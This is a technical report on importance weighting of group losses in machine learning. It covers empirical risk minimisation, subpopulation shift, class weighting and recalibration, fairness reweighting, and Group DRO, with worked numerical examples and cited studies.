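# Importance weighting of group losses: how reweighting changes what a model is trained for, and what it costs

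## Groups, losses and the training mixture

Importance weighting is a technique for fitting a model to data whose make-up differs from that of the cases the model will be used on. It multiplies the loss on each training example (a measure of the model's error on that example) by an importance weight, so that some examples count more in training than others. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) lists uses ranging from correcting mislabelled data to fairness between demographic groups. In the simplest version, every example in a group gets the same weight, and groups that are rarer in the training data than in use get larger weights.

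To see what such weights change, it helps to know what a model trains on when nobody supplies any.

### Loss and risk

A model here is a function f with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction of a label y, such as the kind of bird in the photograph. A loss function ℓ compares the prediction with the true label and returns a number that is higher for worse predictions. A common choice for predicting house prices is the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. Classifiers usually output probabilities, and their standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30, so one confident mistake can add more to the total loss than twenty good predictions.

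The expected risk of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution P that the data come from:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

For a spam filter, this is the average loss over all the mail that might ever arrive. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has all that mail. What people have is a sample, say 10,000 saved messages, and the average loss on the sample is the empirical risk:

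$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule of choosing the model with the smallest average training loss. It is one of the two principles for learning from data that Vapnik (1991) set out in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. People still typically train models this way, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-Population Shifts*.

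Kimura and Hino spell out the argument for ERM. If the examples are drawn independently from P, each term in the sum has expected value R(f), so the average of the terms does too. The argument assumes that f was chosen without looking at the data. Training violates this assumption by choosing f to fit these particular examples, so the training loss of the chosen model tends to be lower than R(f). The argument also assumes that the sample comes from the distribution one cares about, and importance weighting is used when it doesn't.

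### The mixture inside the average

Suppose each example in the data belongs to exactly one of a fixed set of groups. The group risk R_g(f) is the expected loss of the model f on examples from group g. If a hospital uses two makes of scanner, the group risk for the second make is the model's average loss over all the scans that make produces.

Now take the ordinary training average and sort its terms by group. Let n_g be the number of training examples in group g, and p_g = n_g/n the group's share. Multiplying and dividing each group's sum by n_g gives

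$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i \;=\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i\Big) \;=\; \sum_g p_g\,\hat R_g(f)$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and the hat marks an average over the sample. The plain average is thus a weighted average already, with the group shares as its weights. These shares are the training mixture, p. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the same identity for a whole population, with each group's prevalence in place of its share of the sample.

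The rest of this report uses a small example. There are 1,000 training examples, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and the model will be used where the two groups are equally common. ERM minimises 0.9 times the average loss on A plus 0.1 times the average loss on B. Of two candidate models, the first has an average loss of 0.20 on A and 0.80 on B, and the second has 0.30 on both. On the training data, the first model scores 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26 and the second scores 0.30, so ERM picks the first. When the model is used on equal shares of A and B, the first model's average loss is 0.50 and the second's is still 0.30.

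Under this formula, reducing the average loss on A by 0.01 lowers the ERM objective as much as reducing the average loss on B by 0.09. This nine-to-one ratio reflects how much data each group has, perhaps because the hospital bought one make of scanner years before the other, rather than a decision that A matters nine times as much.

A group's share of the training data determines how much its losses count in the objective, but does not by itself determine how well the trained model does on that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by fine-tuning models (training them further from an existing state) on datasets of constant size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was about the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any older patients. On photographs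 of skin lesions, grouped by source collection, accuracy on one collection fell by almost 10% when the fine-tuning data included none of its images. The researchers link the difference to how far apart the model, before fine-tuning, already places the two groups in its internal representation of the data.

Rolf and colleagues allow for the same thing in their model of group risk, which has one term that shrinks with the number of examples from the group itself and another that shrinks with the total number from all groups. Where most of the benefit of more data comes through the second term, examples from A are nearly as good for B as B's own. Even so, the composition of the dataset was the most consistent determinant of how well each group fared in their experiments. So the groups' shares of the data often matter a good deal, but how much they matter also depends on how far examples from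 one group help another.

### When the shares change

The move from 900 and 100 examples in training to equal numbers in use is a subpopulation shift, in which the group shares change but the distribution of data within each group does not. If P_g is the distribution of examples within group g, the training data come from the mixture Σ p_g P_g and the data in use come from Σ q_g P_g. The shares q_g make up the target mixture, and in the running example each is one half.

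*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, separates this case, where the groups' shares change, from one where the test data contain groups that were absent from training, such as patients at a new hospital. Its examples of changing shares include online comments grouped by demographic and satellite images grouped by region. On the satellite images, a model trained on all regions together classified land use correctly for 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. (The test images were also more recent than the training images, so more than the regional shares had changed.) The distinction matters for weighting because a group with no training examples has no losses to multiply. It can also be hard to draw, since a group may be so rare in training that it is effectively new.

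Papers define "subpopulation shift" differently. Kimura and Hino describe it as a change in the statistical characteristics of a subgroup, so the data within a group can change too. Holstege and colleagues use a stricter definition in which the distribution within each group stays fixed, and group weights depend on that assumption. If the maker of scanner B changes its sensor, new B scans will look different from the 100 in the training set, and counting each of those 100 five times will not correct for the difference.

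### Three ways to draw the groups

Whether a change is a subpopulation shift depends on how the groups are defined. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, describes three usual ways to define them.

The groups can be the labels. A dataset for detecting a disease might hold 50 healthy patients for every sick one, with "healthy" and "sick" as the groups. This is called class imbalance, and when the groups' shares change, statisticians call it target shift or label shift.

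One can also group examples by an attribute, meaning a property other than the label, such as the patient's sex, the camera used, or the language variety of a text. Much of the work on fairness groups data this way, often to make the model as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

The remaining choice is to define one group for each pair of label and attribute. People do this when the two are spuriously correlated, meaning that they go together in the training data for no reason that will hold elsewhere. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it, words such as "never" are disproportionately common in the contradictions. A model can do well on average by treating "never" as a sign of contradiction, but it will then fail on pairs where the word appears and the sentences agree.

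The usual picture of this is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenery. The backgrounds are ocean or lake on one side, bamboo or broadleaf forest on the other. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl carry the label "waterbird"; everything else is a "landbird". In the training set 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. That gives four groups among 4,795 images (the two middle counts follow from the total and the 95% rule):

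| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | about 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right on about 95% of these images but wrong on every waterbird on land. The test set doesn't have this correlation, since half of each type of bird appears on each background.

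In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ordinary ERM. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst, a measure called worst-group accuracy. The average weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the total. The network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, and made errors only on new images, so the group's small share does not fully explain the failure.

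Coarser groups would have hidden the correlation between bird type and background. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, which looks like a mild imbalance, and water backgrounds make up 26%. Raising the weight of all waterbirds together leaves 95% of them on water, so the background still predicts the label as well as before. With only two groups, "waterbird" and "landbird", the change from training to test is not strictly a subpopulation shift, because the mix of backgrounds within each group changes.

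### How training proceeds

Computers rarely find the minimiser of the empirical risk in a single calculation. Gradient descent starts from some setting of the parameters, computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. The training mixture affects the direction of every step. In the running example, the direction is 0.9 times the average direction for group A plus 0.1 times the average direction for group B.

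Computing the direction from all the data is slow, so most training computes each step from a minibatch, a small random selection of examples. Sagawa and colleagues used minibatches of 128 images on Waterbirds. A random batch of that size contains an average of one or two images of waterbirds on land, and more than one in five batches contain none.

Regularisation is any method that discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. The most common method adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the squares of the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised this penalty to 10,000 times its usual strength for some of their Waterbirds runs. Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training before the loss has gone as low as it can. Sagawa and colleagues also stopped some runs after one pass through the images, compared with 300 passes in their standard run.

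### Where the weights come from

Correcting a lopsided sample by weighting is older than machine learning. Survey samplers often deliberately select some kinds of people at a higher rate than others, then divide each answer by that person's chance of selection. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general estimator of this form in 1952. Physicists had already arrived at much the same correction through Monte Carlo estimation, which uses random simulation to compute averages. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the idea in two papers of June 1949 by Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel, who worked on how radiation weakens in thick shields. They first called it "quota sampling", and the term "importance sampling" appeared in print in 1950. A footnote from that year reports a remark by the statistician W. Edwards Deming that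 samplers in the social sciences had known the method for many years. Kimura and Hino cite a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira for the version that trains a model on a weighted loss. There, the weight is an input's probability density when the model is used divided by its density in training. With groups, that ratio reduces to the group's target share divided by its training share.

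## How group weights change the distribution a model is trained for

Written as a formula, the importance weight for group g is

$$w_g = \frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

In the running example, the weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The 900 examples from A now count as 500, and so do the 100 from B. The weighted average losses of the two candidate models are 0.50 and 0.30, the same as they would have in use, so weighted training picks the second model, whereas ERM picked the first.

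### From the training mixture to the target mixture

To see that this works for any groups and any model, take the expected weighted loss on an example from the training mixture. The example belongs to group g with probability p_g, and every example in that group has the same weight, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w_g\,\ell] \;=\; \sum_g p_g\, w_g\, R_g(f) \;=\; \sum_g p_g\,\frac{q_g}{p_g}\, R_g(f) \;=\; \sum_g q_g\, R_g(f)$$

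The last sum is the expected loss under the target mixture. The training shares have cancelled.

Holstege and colleagues give the same identity for density ratios in general. Estimating such densities is very hard for photographs. It is unnecessary with groups, because the within-group distribution P_g appears in both densities and cancels in the ratio, leaving only the group shares to find.

The same cancellation happens in the sample, so the weighted training average equals the sum over groups of q_g times the group's average loss. Rolf and colleagues point out that, for a model fixed in advance, this average is an unbiased estimate of the target risk. Large weights make the estimate noisier.

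The derivation needs two conditions. The first is that every group in the target mixture appears in training, since otherwise p_g is zero and the weight is undefined. If a third make of scanner will supply 20% of the scans in use but supplied none of the training data, the weighted average covers only 80% of the target, and no choice of weights can cover the rest.

The other condition, which defines a subpopulation shift, is that P_g must be the same in training and in use. Suppose the new sensor in scanner B raises the second model's loss on B from 0.30 to 0.50. The weighted training average is still 0.30, but the average loss in use is 0.40. Weighting makes this error matter more, because the 100 outdated scans from B now supply half of the objective instead of a tenth.

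### The mixture that a set of weights implies

People often set weights without a target mixture in mind, for instance by raising the weight on a rare group until the model does better on it. Any positive weights still imply a mixture. Rolf and colleagues use this fact in a proof: the expected weighted loss is a constant c times the expected loss under a mixture whose shares are proportional to w_g p_g. This is the effective training mixture:

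$$r_g = \frac{w_g\,p_g}{c}, \qquad c = \sum_h w_h\,p_h$$

In the running example, with a weight of 1 on A and 3 on B, multiplying each group's share by its weight gives 0.9 and 0.3, so the model is in effect trained for a population that is 75% A and 25% B. Only the ratio between the weights affects this mixture, so weights of 0.556 and 5 give the same equal shares as weights of 1 and 9.

The constant c does affect training in other ways. It is 1 for the weights q_g/p_g but 1.8 for weights of 1 and 9, which makes every gradient 1.8 times as long. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as taking steps 1.8 times as large. Some optimisers, such as Adam, cancel most of the difference by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradients. A larger c also weakens any penalty on the parameters relative to the loss. Differences between weighted and unweighted training can therefore be due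 to step size. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by scaling its weights so that a model that had learned only how common each class is would start from the same expected loss with or without them.

Group weights don't change the proportions inside each group. If 90 of the 100 scans in B show adults and 10 show children, a weight of 5 makes them count as 450 and 50, so children are still a tenth of B. If five of the 100 scans have the wrong label, they count as 25 wrong labels. This is a limitation, but it also makes the method predictable. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that when groups are defined by class, reweighting changes only each class's share of the data, never the distribution within a class. The data the model is used on may also differ from the training data within groups.

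### When the best model moves

A different objective need not have a different minimiser. Take the least flexible model possible, which predicts one number m for everyone, and train it with squared loss. Let the average outcome be 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Apart from the spread within each group, which m cannot affect, the objective is

$$r_A\,(m-0)^2 + r_B\,(m-1)^2$$

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives m = r_B, so the best prediction equals B's share of the effective training mixture. This is 0.1 without weights and 0.5 with weights of 0.556 for A and 5 for B. Changing the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the squared error on equal shares of A and B from 0.41 to 0.25, but raises the error on group A from 0.01 to 0.25.

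If the model can take the group as an input, it can predict 0 for A and 1 for B, which is the best it can do with any positive weights. The weights mattered before only because the model had to predict one number for both groups. More generally, if a single function f* has the lowest possible risk on every group, it also minimises every weighted sum of those risks. With unlimited data, weighted and unweighted training then reach the same solution.

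Even with a flexible model, such an f* exists only if the best prediction for a given input is the same in every group. Suppose a pattern on a scan is equally common in both groups, but 20% of the patients who show it in A have the disease, compared with 60% in B, and nothing in the scan reveals the group. The best prediction for that pattern is the average of the two rates weighted by the groups' shares, which is 24% under the training mixture and 40% under equal shares.

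### Shimodaira's result

Statisticians call the remaining case covariate shift: the relation between input and label is the same everywhere, and only the frequency of the inputs changes. Most later work starts from a result in Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The best weights depend on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and label. In large samples, if the model is misspecified, it is best to weight each example by the ratio of its input's density in the target distribution to its density in the training distribution, whereas a correctly specified model does best with equal weights, which is ordinary training. For samples of moderate size the best choice lies in between, and Shimodaira proposed selecting the weights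 with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

Suppose the true relation is y = x², with no noise, and the model is a straight line, so it is misspecified. Inputs in group A are 0 or 1, equally often, and inputs in group B are 1 or 2, equally often. If the training data is 90% A and 10% B, the unweighted least-squares line has a slope of about 1.41 and predicts 2.68 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Weighting the groups equally raises the slope to 2 and the prediction to 3.5. The weighted line is worse at x = 0, where it predicts −0.5 instead of −0.15, but its average squared error on the target mixture of equal shares is 0.25, compared with about 0.48 for the unweighted line. A model that includes an x² term fits all three points exactly with any weights.

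Lecture slides by Tian (2024) give a short argument for the correctly specified case, with true parameters θ*. At any input x, the expected extra log loss from using another θ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of labels and the one θ predicts. This divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is never negative. So θ* does at least as well as any other θ at every x, and therefore also on average over any mixture of inputs.

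*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of correctly specified models, no method, weighted or not, has a better worst-case error on a limited sample than unweighted maximum likelihood (training on the log loss), up to a constant factor. The paper also shows that weighting is optimal in the same sense in some misspecified cases.

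Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to be roughly well specified. That may be true of what these models can represent, but the main theorem assumes a training loss with a single local minimum, which neural networks generally do not have. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) found no systematic studies of misspecified models with more parameters than data points. Networks that fit every training example exactly can also stop responding to weights for a separate reason, related to how training ends.

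### When the groups are classes

If the groups are the labels themselves, the best prediction moves even for a perfectly flexible model. Call the two classes 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 for an input x (its probability divided by the probability of class 0) are p₁P₁(x) divided by p₀P₀(x). Weighting replaces p₁ with w₁p₁ and p₀ with w₀p₀, so

$$\text{weighted odds} \;=\; \frac{w_1}{w_0}\times\text{true odds}$$

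The weights multiply the odds of every prediction by the same number, k = w₁/w₀, which adds ln k to the log-odds. This holds for the log loss, the squared loss and any other loss for which the true probability is the best prediction.

Suppose group A is healthy patients, with weight 0.556, and group B is sick patients, with weight 5. The weights have a ratio of 9, so weighting multiplies the odds of disease by 9. A patient whose true probability of disease is 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, which become even, so the model outputs 0.5. It outputs 0.083 when the true probability is 0.01, and 0.9 when it is 0.5.

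Whether these outputs are wrong depends on why someone applied the weights. In a clinic where half the patients really are sick, 0.5 is the correct probability for that patient. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general rule for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that the examples within each class stay the same. But people often weight a rare class only to stop the model from ignoring it, and then use the model on a population where the class is as rare as before. The outputs are then far too high. To recover a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the event happens, take the model's output s and compute

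$$\frac{s}{s + k\,(1-s)}$$

With k = 9, an output of 0.5 goes back to 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5) = 0.1.

Multiplying all the odds by 9 does not change the ranking of patients. In the ideal case, a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted model's output therefore labels the same patients sick as a threshold of 0.1 on the unweighted model's output. Elkan concluded that it is usually better to train on the data as they are and move the threshold. He also argued that class weights barely change what some standard methods learn. A Bayesian classifier of the kind he discusses models each class separately, so a change in class frequency alters only its estimate of the base rate. Decision trees split the data by one attribute after another, and class frequencies have no effect on one common rule for choosing splits and little effect on the others.

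Autor and colleagues found that, for neural networks, weighting during training can be worse than adjusting the outputs afterwards. They trained networks on chest X-rays and two standard collections of small photographs, mostly giving one class 99 times the weight of each other class. They compared weighted training with unweighted training followed by the multi-class version of the odds formula, scoring both on the weighted loss. Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in all seven comparisons, including one where the weights were set to balance the classes. For pneumonia, the average loss over five runs was 0.749 with adjustment and 0.805 with weighted training. The final classifications improved less, and those for two of the chest conditions did not improve.

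Autor and colleagues argue that heavy weights flatten the predictions. With a ratio of 99, a patient whose true probability is 0.2 should get a prediction of 0.96, and one whose true probability is 0.6 should get 0.99. Learning to tell those two patients apart hardly changes the output, so it reduces the loss only slightly, and gradient descent has little signal to learn from. The argument applies most strongly to extreme weights, and they allow that weighting could help where the classes are very easy to separate.

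### When the correction fails

The formula for recovering probabilities works only if the model has shifted its log-odds by exactly the amount the weights call for, and a model trained on limited data may not have done so. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, measured the difference on data from the bank Santander, where a model ranks 24 products by how likely a customer is to add each one in the following month. A common method weights each product's positive examples by its ratio of negatives to positives, which ranged from 78 to more than eight million. Because each product has its own weight, even the ideal shift changes the order of the products and harms the ranking. Weighting lowered the ranking score of a model built from many small decision trees from 0.808 to 0.117. Adding the ideal shifts to an unweighted model's log-odds reproduced only 23% of that fall.

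Most of the rest came from extreme outputs. A group of training examples with one positive and a thousand negatives should get a probability of about 0.001, but a weight of a million on the positive raises it to 0.999. About a sixth of the stored probabilities had rounded to exactly 1, so no formula could recover their order. Fitting a separate correction curve for each product on held-out labels brought the score back to 0.784. A neural network trained on the same rows matched the theory much more closely, and the ideal shift accounted for 98% of its loss.

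The formula also fails if the method used to balance the classes changes the examples within them. SMOTE, for example, creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the analytic correction to models trained this way and found no improvement in calibration. Randomly deleting examples of the common class doesn't change the distribution within either class, so the correction is valid in that case.

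Class balancing has worked poorly in medical prediction, where people act on the probability itself. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes how Goorbergh and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a standard model that adds up its inputs to give the log-odds. Deleting common examples, duplicating rare ones and using SMOTE all produced probabilities that were much too high for the rare class. None of these methods ranked patients better than no correction, and they improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold would have. The review also cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibrating afterwards did not always correct the probabilities. These experiments resampled the data instead of weighting the loss, but both change the class mixture in the same way.

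Someone with held-out data from the real population can fit the correction instead of calculating it. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic regression from the model's outputs to the true labels. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) shows that Platt scaling may be appropriate after deleting common examples if it would also have calibrated a model trained on the full data. Otherwise, the paper recommends fitting a flexible curve to the model's log-odds.

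### Weights that separate an attribute from the outcome

When each group is a pair of label and attribute, the shift in log-odds depends on the attribute value. In Waterbirds, for example, weights can make the four groups equally common. If the background is always clear from the image, these weights multiply the odds of "waterbird" by about 62 for birds on land, where there are 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, and divide them by nearly six for birds on water. The background alone then no longer helps predict the label, so a model has to rely on the bird itself.

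Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, designed weights to do this for attributes such as sex or ethnicity. Their target mixture keeps the share of each attribute value and the share of each outcome as they are in the data, but makes the two statistically independent. For attribute value s and outcome c, the weight is

$$w(s,c) = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)}$$

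which is the share that the pair would have under independence, divided by the share it actually has.

Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants, in which four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if acceptance were independent of sex, accepted women would make up 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. After weighting, the women count as three acceptances and two rejections, and so do the men. Kamiran and Calders reasoned that a classifier trained on data without the disparity would probably show less of it in its predictions. In their main setting, the group attribute is used only during training, to calculate the weights, and the classifier makes predictions without it.

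These weights push down the predictions for whichever group has the higher rate of the outcome. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a correctly specified logistic regression that includes the group as an input, the weights shift each group's predicted log-odds by the log-odds of the overall rate minus the log-odds of the group's own rate. A large group's own rate is close to the overall rate, which it dominates, so its predictions barely move, while a small group's move further.

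To measure the consequences, they simulated data in which the true risks were known. Each dataset had 10,000 people, split into 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of them. The event happened to 10% of group B and to about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, depending on the condition. They repeated each of the six conditions 3,000 times and trained six kinds of classifier with and without the weights, counting a prediction as positive if the probability was above 0.5. For logistic regression, the group with the higher rate fared as follows:

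| Size of the higher-rate group | Its event rate | Shift in log-odds | Rise in share of cases missed | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 13.5% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% of the data | 13.5% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% of the data | 10% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% of the data | 10% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

With a shift of −0.26, a member of the minority needs a true risk of about 56%, rather than 50%, to get a positive prediction. The share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, which is progress by the usual fairness measures, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority and the rest from missing fewer in the majority. When the minority instead had the lower rate, the weights cut its share of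 missed cases by 11.2 points.

In the condition with a higher-rate minority, the weights also removed only about half of the gap in positive predictions, reducing it from 4.1 to 2.1 points. The simulation gave people in group A log-odds 0.7 higher than otherwise identical people in group B, but the weights move the two groups toward each other by only about 0.34. Making group and outcome independent overall does not make them independent among people with the same other characteristics.

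All six classifiers missed more cases in a higher-rate minority, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. For the decision tree, the weights created a gap of 4.3 points where there had been almost none. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition, so someone who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference in missed cases.

Ionescu and colleagues generated all their data with accurate labels, and the harm they describe depends on that accuracy. They give postpartum depression as a case where the labels may be misleading, because clinics are less likely to screen and treat women from ethnic minorities. If a minority's true rate is higher but many of its cases go unrecorded, its recorded rate can be lower than everyone else's. The same weights would then raise the minority's predicted risk, which may bring the predictions closer to the truth.

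## Choosing the target mixture

Calculating the weight q_g/p_g requires choosing a target mixture q, because the training data alone do not determine it. People usually choose either the group shares they expect when the model is used or equal shares for every group. When they cannot predict the shares, some train for whichever mixture the model performs worst on.

### Expected shares and equal shares

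Weighting the groups by their expected shares at deployment makes the weighted loss an estimate of the deployment loss, provided the forecast is right. A wrong forecast does harm only when it changes which model looks best. In the running example, the model with losses of 0.20 on A and 0.80 on B has an average loss of 0.20 + 0.60q_B, where q_B is B's share, while the other model has a loss of 0.30 at any mixture. The two losses are equal when B's share is one sixth. A hospital that trains for equal shares and then gets 30% of its scans from B still has the better model. If it gets only 10% from B, it has the worse one, with a loss of 0.30 instead of 0.26.

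A hospital that is unsure of the shares can train for its average forecast, because the average loss is linear in the shares. If B's share is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, training for 40% minimises the expected loss. If the hospital has no reason to expect more of one group than of another, its average forecast is equal shares. Others choose equal shares for fairness, so that a group's size in the data doesn't affect how much it counts. With equal shares, the objective is the plain average of the group losses, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) call the balanced empirical risk in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*.

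A target that gives every group an equal share depends on how the groups are defined. With two groups, A and B, splitting A at random into two groups would raise its total share from one half to two thirds, although the data have not changed. Equal shares also don't guarantee equal losses, since some groups are harder to fit than others.

### Training for the worst mixture

If the future shares are unknown and a bad result for any group would be unacceptable, one can look for the model that does best under its own worst mixture:

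$$\min_f \max_q \sum_g q_g R_g(f) \;=\; \min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

The two sides are equal because an average of group risks cannot exceed the largest of them, and equals it when that group has all the weight. The worst mixture for any model is therefore its worst group alone. In the running example, the two models' worst-group losses are 0.80 and 0.30, so the second is preferred without any forecast of the mixture. The drawback is that only the worst group's loss counts. A model with losses of 0.05 on A and 0.31 on B would rank below the one with 0.30 on both.

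This approach is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Earlier work had used it for changes in label shares and in data sources, and Sagawa and colleagues gave it a training algorithm that suits neural networks. The algorithm starts from some mixture q, usually equal shares, and repeats four operations:

1. Measure the average loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's share by the exponential of its loss times a step size η.
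3. Divide the shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take one gradient step on the model, using the loss weighted by the new shares.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \hat R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta \hat R_h}}$$

Suppose q starts at 0.5 for each group, η is 1, and the current model has losses of 0.20 on A and 0.80 on B. The exponentials are 1.221 and 2.226, so the products are 0.611 and 1.113. Dividing by their sum, 1.724, gives shares of 0.354 for A and 0.646 for B. Suppose that after a gradient step with those shares, the model's losses are 0.25 on A and 0.60 on B. The second update multiplies 0.354 by 1.284 and 0.646 by 1.822, which gives 0.455 and 1.177. Dividing by their sum gives new shares of 0.279 and 0.721. Dividing these by the training shares of 0.9 and 0.1 gives importance weights of 0.31 and 7.21, so each example from B counts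 about 23 times as much as one from A.

Each update multiplies the ratio of B's share to A's by exp(η × (B's loss − A's loss)). The shares therefore depend on the sum of all past differences, and they stop moving only when the losses are equal. An earlier algorithm, by Oren and colleagues, trained on the worst group at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found that this could be unstable. The gradual update avoids the instability and adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

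They compared Group DRO with ERM and with equal shares on three datasets. On Waterbirds, equal shares imply a weight of 21.4 for each waterbird on land and 0.34 for each landbird on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, where the model predicts whether hair is blond or dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. These are the worst-group accuracies on test data:

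| Dataset | ERM | Equal shares | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal shares accounted for most of the improvement over ERM, and Group DRO added only a few points. On MultiNLI, equal shares did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because they overemphasized the rarest group. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points below ERM's. All three methods used tuned penalties and stopping times. Without them, Group DRO can overfit a large network and lose most of its advantage.

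### Whether fixed weights could do the same

Group DRO keeps changing q during training, but when the losses are convex in the parameters, some fixed q has the same solution. At the worst-case solution, no small change to the parameters can lower the loss of every worst group at once, or that change would give a better solution. The gradients of those groups must therefore cancel when weighted by some set of shares. A convex loss never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, so a point where the weighted gradient is zero is also a minimum of the weighted loss, and ordinary training with those shares would find it.

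The earlier model that predicts one number m for everyone shows this. Without noise, its losses are m² on A and (1 − m)² on B. The larger of the two is smallest at m = 0.5. The slopes there are 1 and −1, which cancel under equal shares, which is why training with equal shares gave the same prediction.

With non-convex losses, a zero gradient no longer guarantees a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues construct a counterexample with two data points, and a simplified version uses three candidate models. The first has losses of 0 on group A and 1 on group B, the second has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But under any fixed shares, one of the other two has an average loss of 0.5 or less, below the third's 0.6, so weighted training never picks the third. If the losses were convex, the parameters halfway between the first two models would give losses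 of at most 0.5 on both groups, so the third would not have the lowest worst-group loss.

Even for convex losses, finding the right fixed shares is as hard as solving the worst-case problem. Much recent theory is about solving that problem faster. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, consider m groups with an average of n̄ examples each. The standard method needs computation proportional to m ln m/ε² to get within ε of the best worst-group training loss. Their method needs computation proportional to m√(n̄ ln m)/ε, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as much computation instead of a hundred times. Constants aside, with ten groups of 10,000 examples each, their method needs less computation once the required error is below about 0.015. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally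 Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) swaps the minimum and the maximum to solve for the shares directly, and uses the result to prove that the estimated parameters converge quickly as the amount of data grows.

Most such guarantees cover only convex losses. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for a non-convex case, a single artificial neuron trained on groups whose labels may be arbitrarily wrong. The trained neuron's worst-group loss is at most a constant factor times the best possible, plus a small error. The objective can include a penalty for moving q away from equal shares. Increasing this penalty from zero shifts the objective from ordinary Group DRO to nearly the balanced objective. A single neuron is much simpler than a deep network, though a version of the algorithm also showed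 promise in language-model training.

### Noisy groups and excess loss

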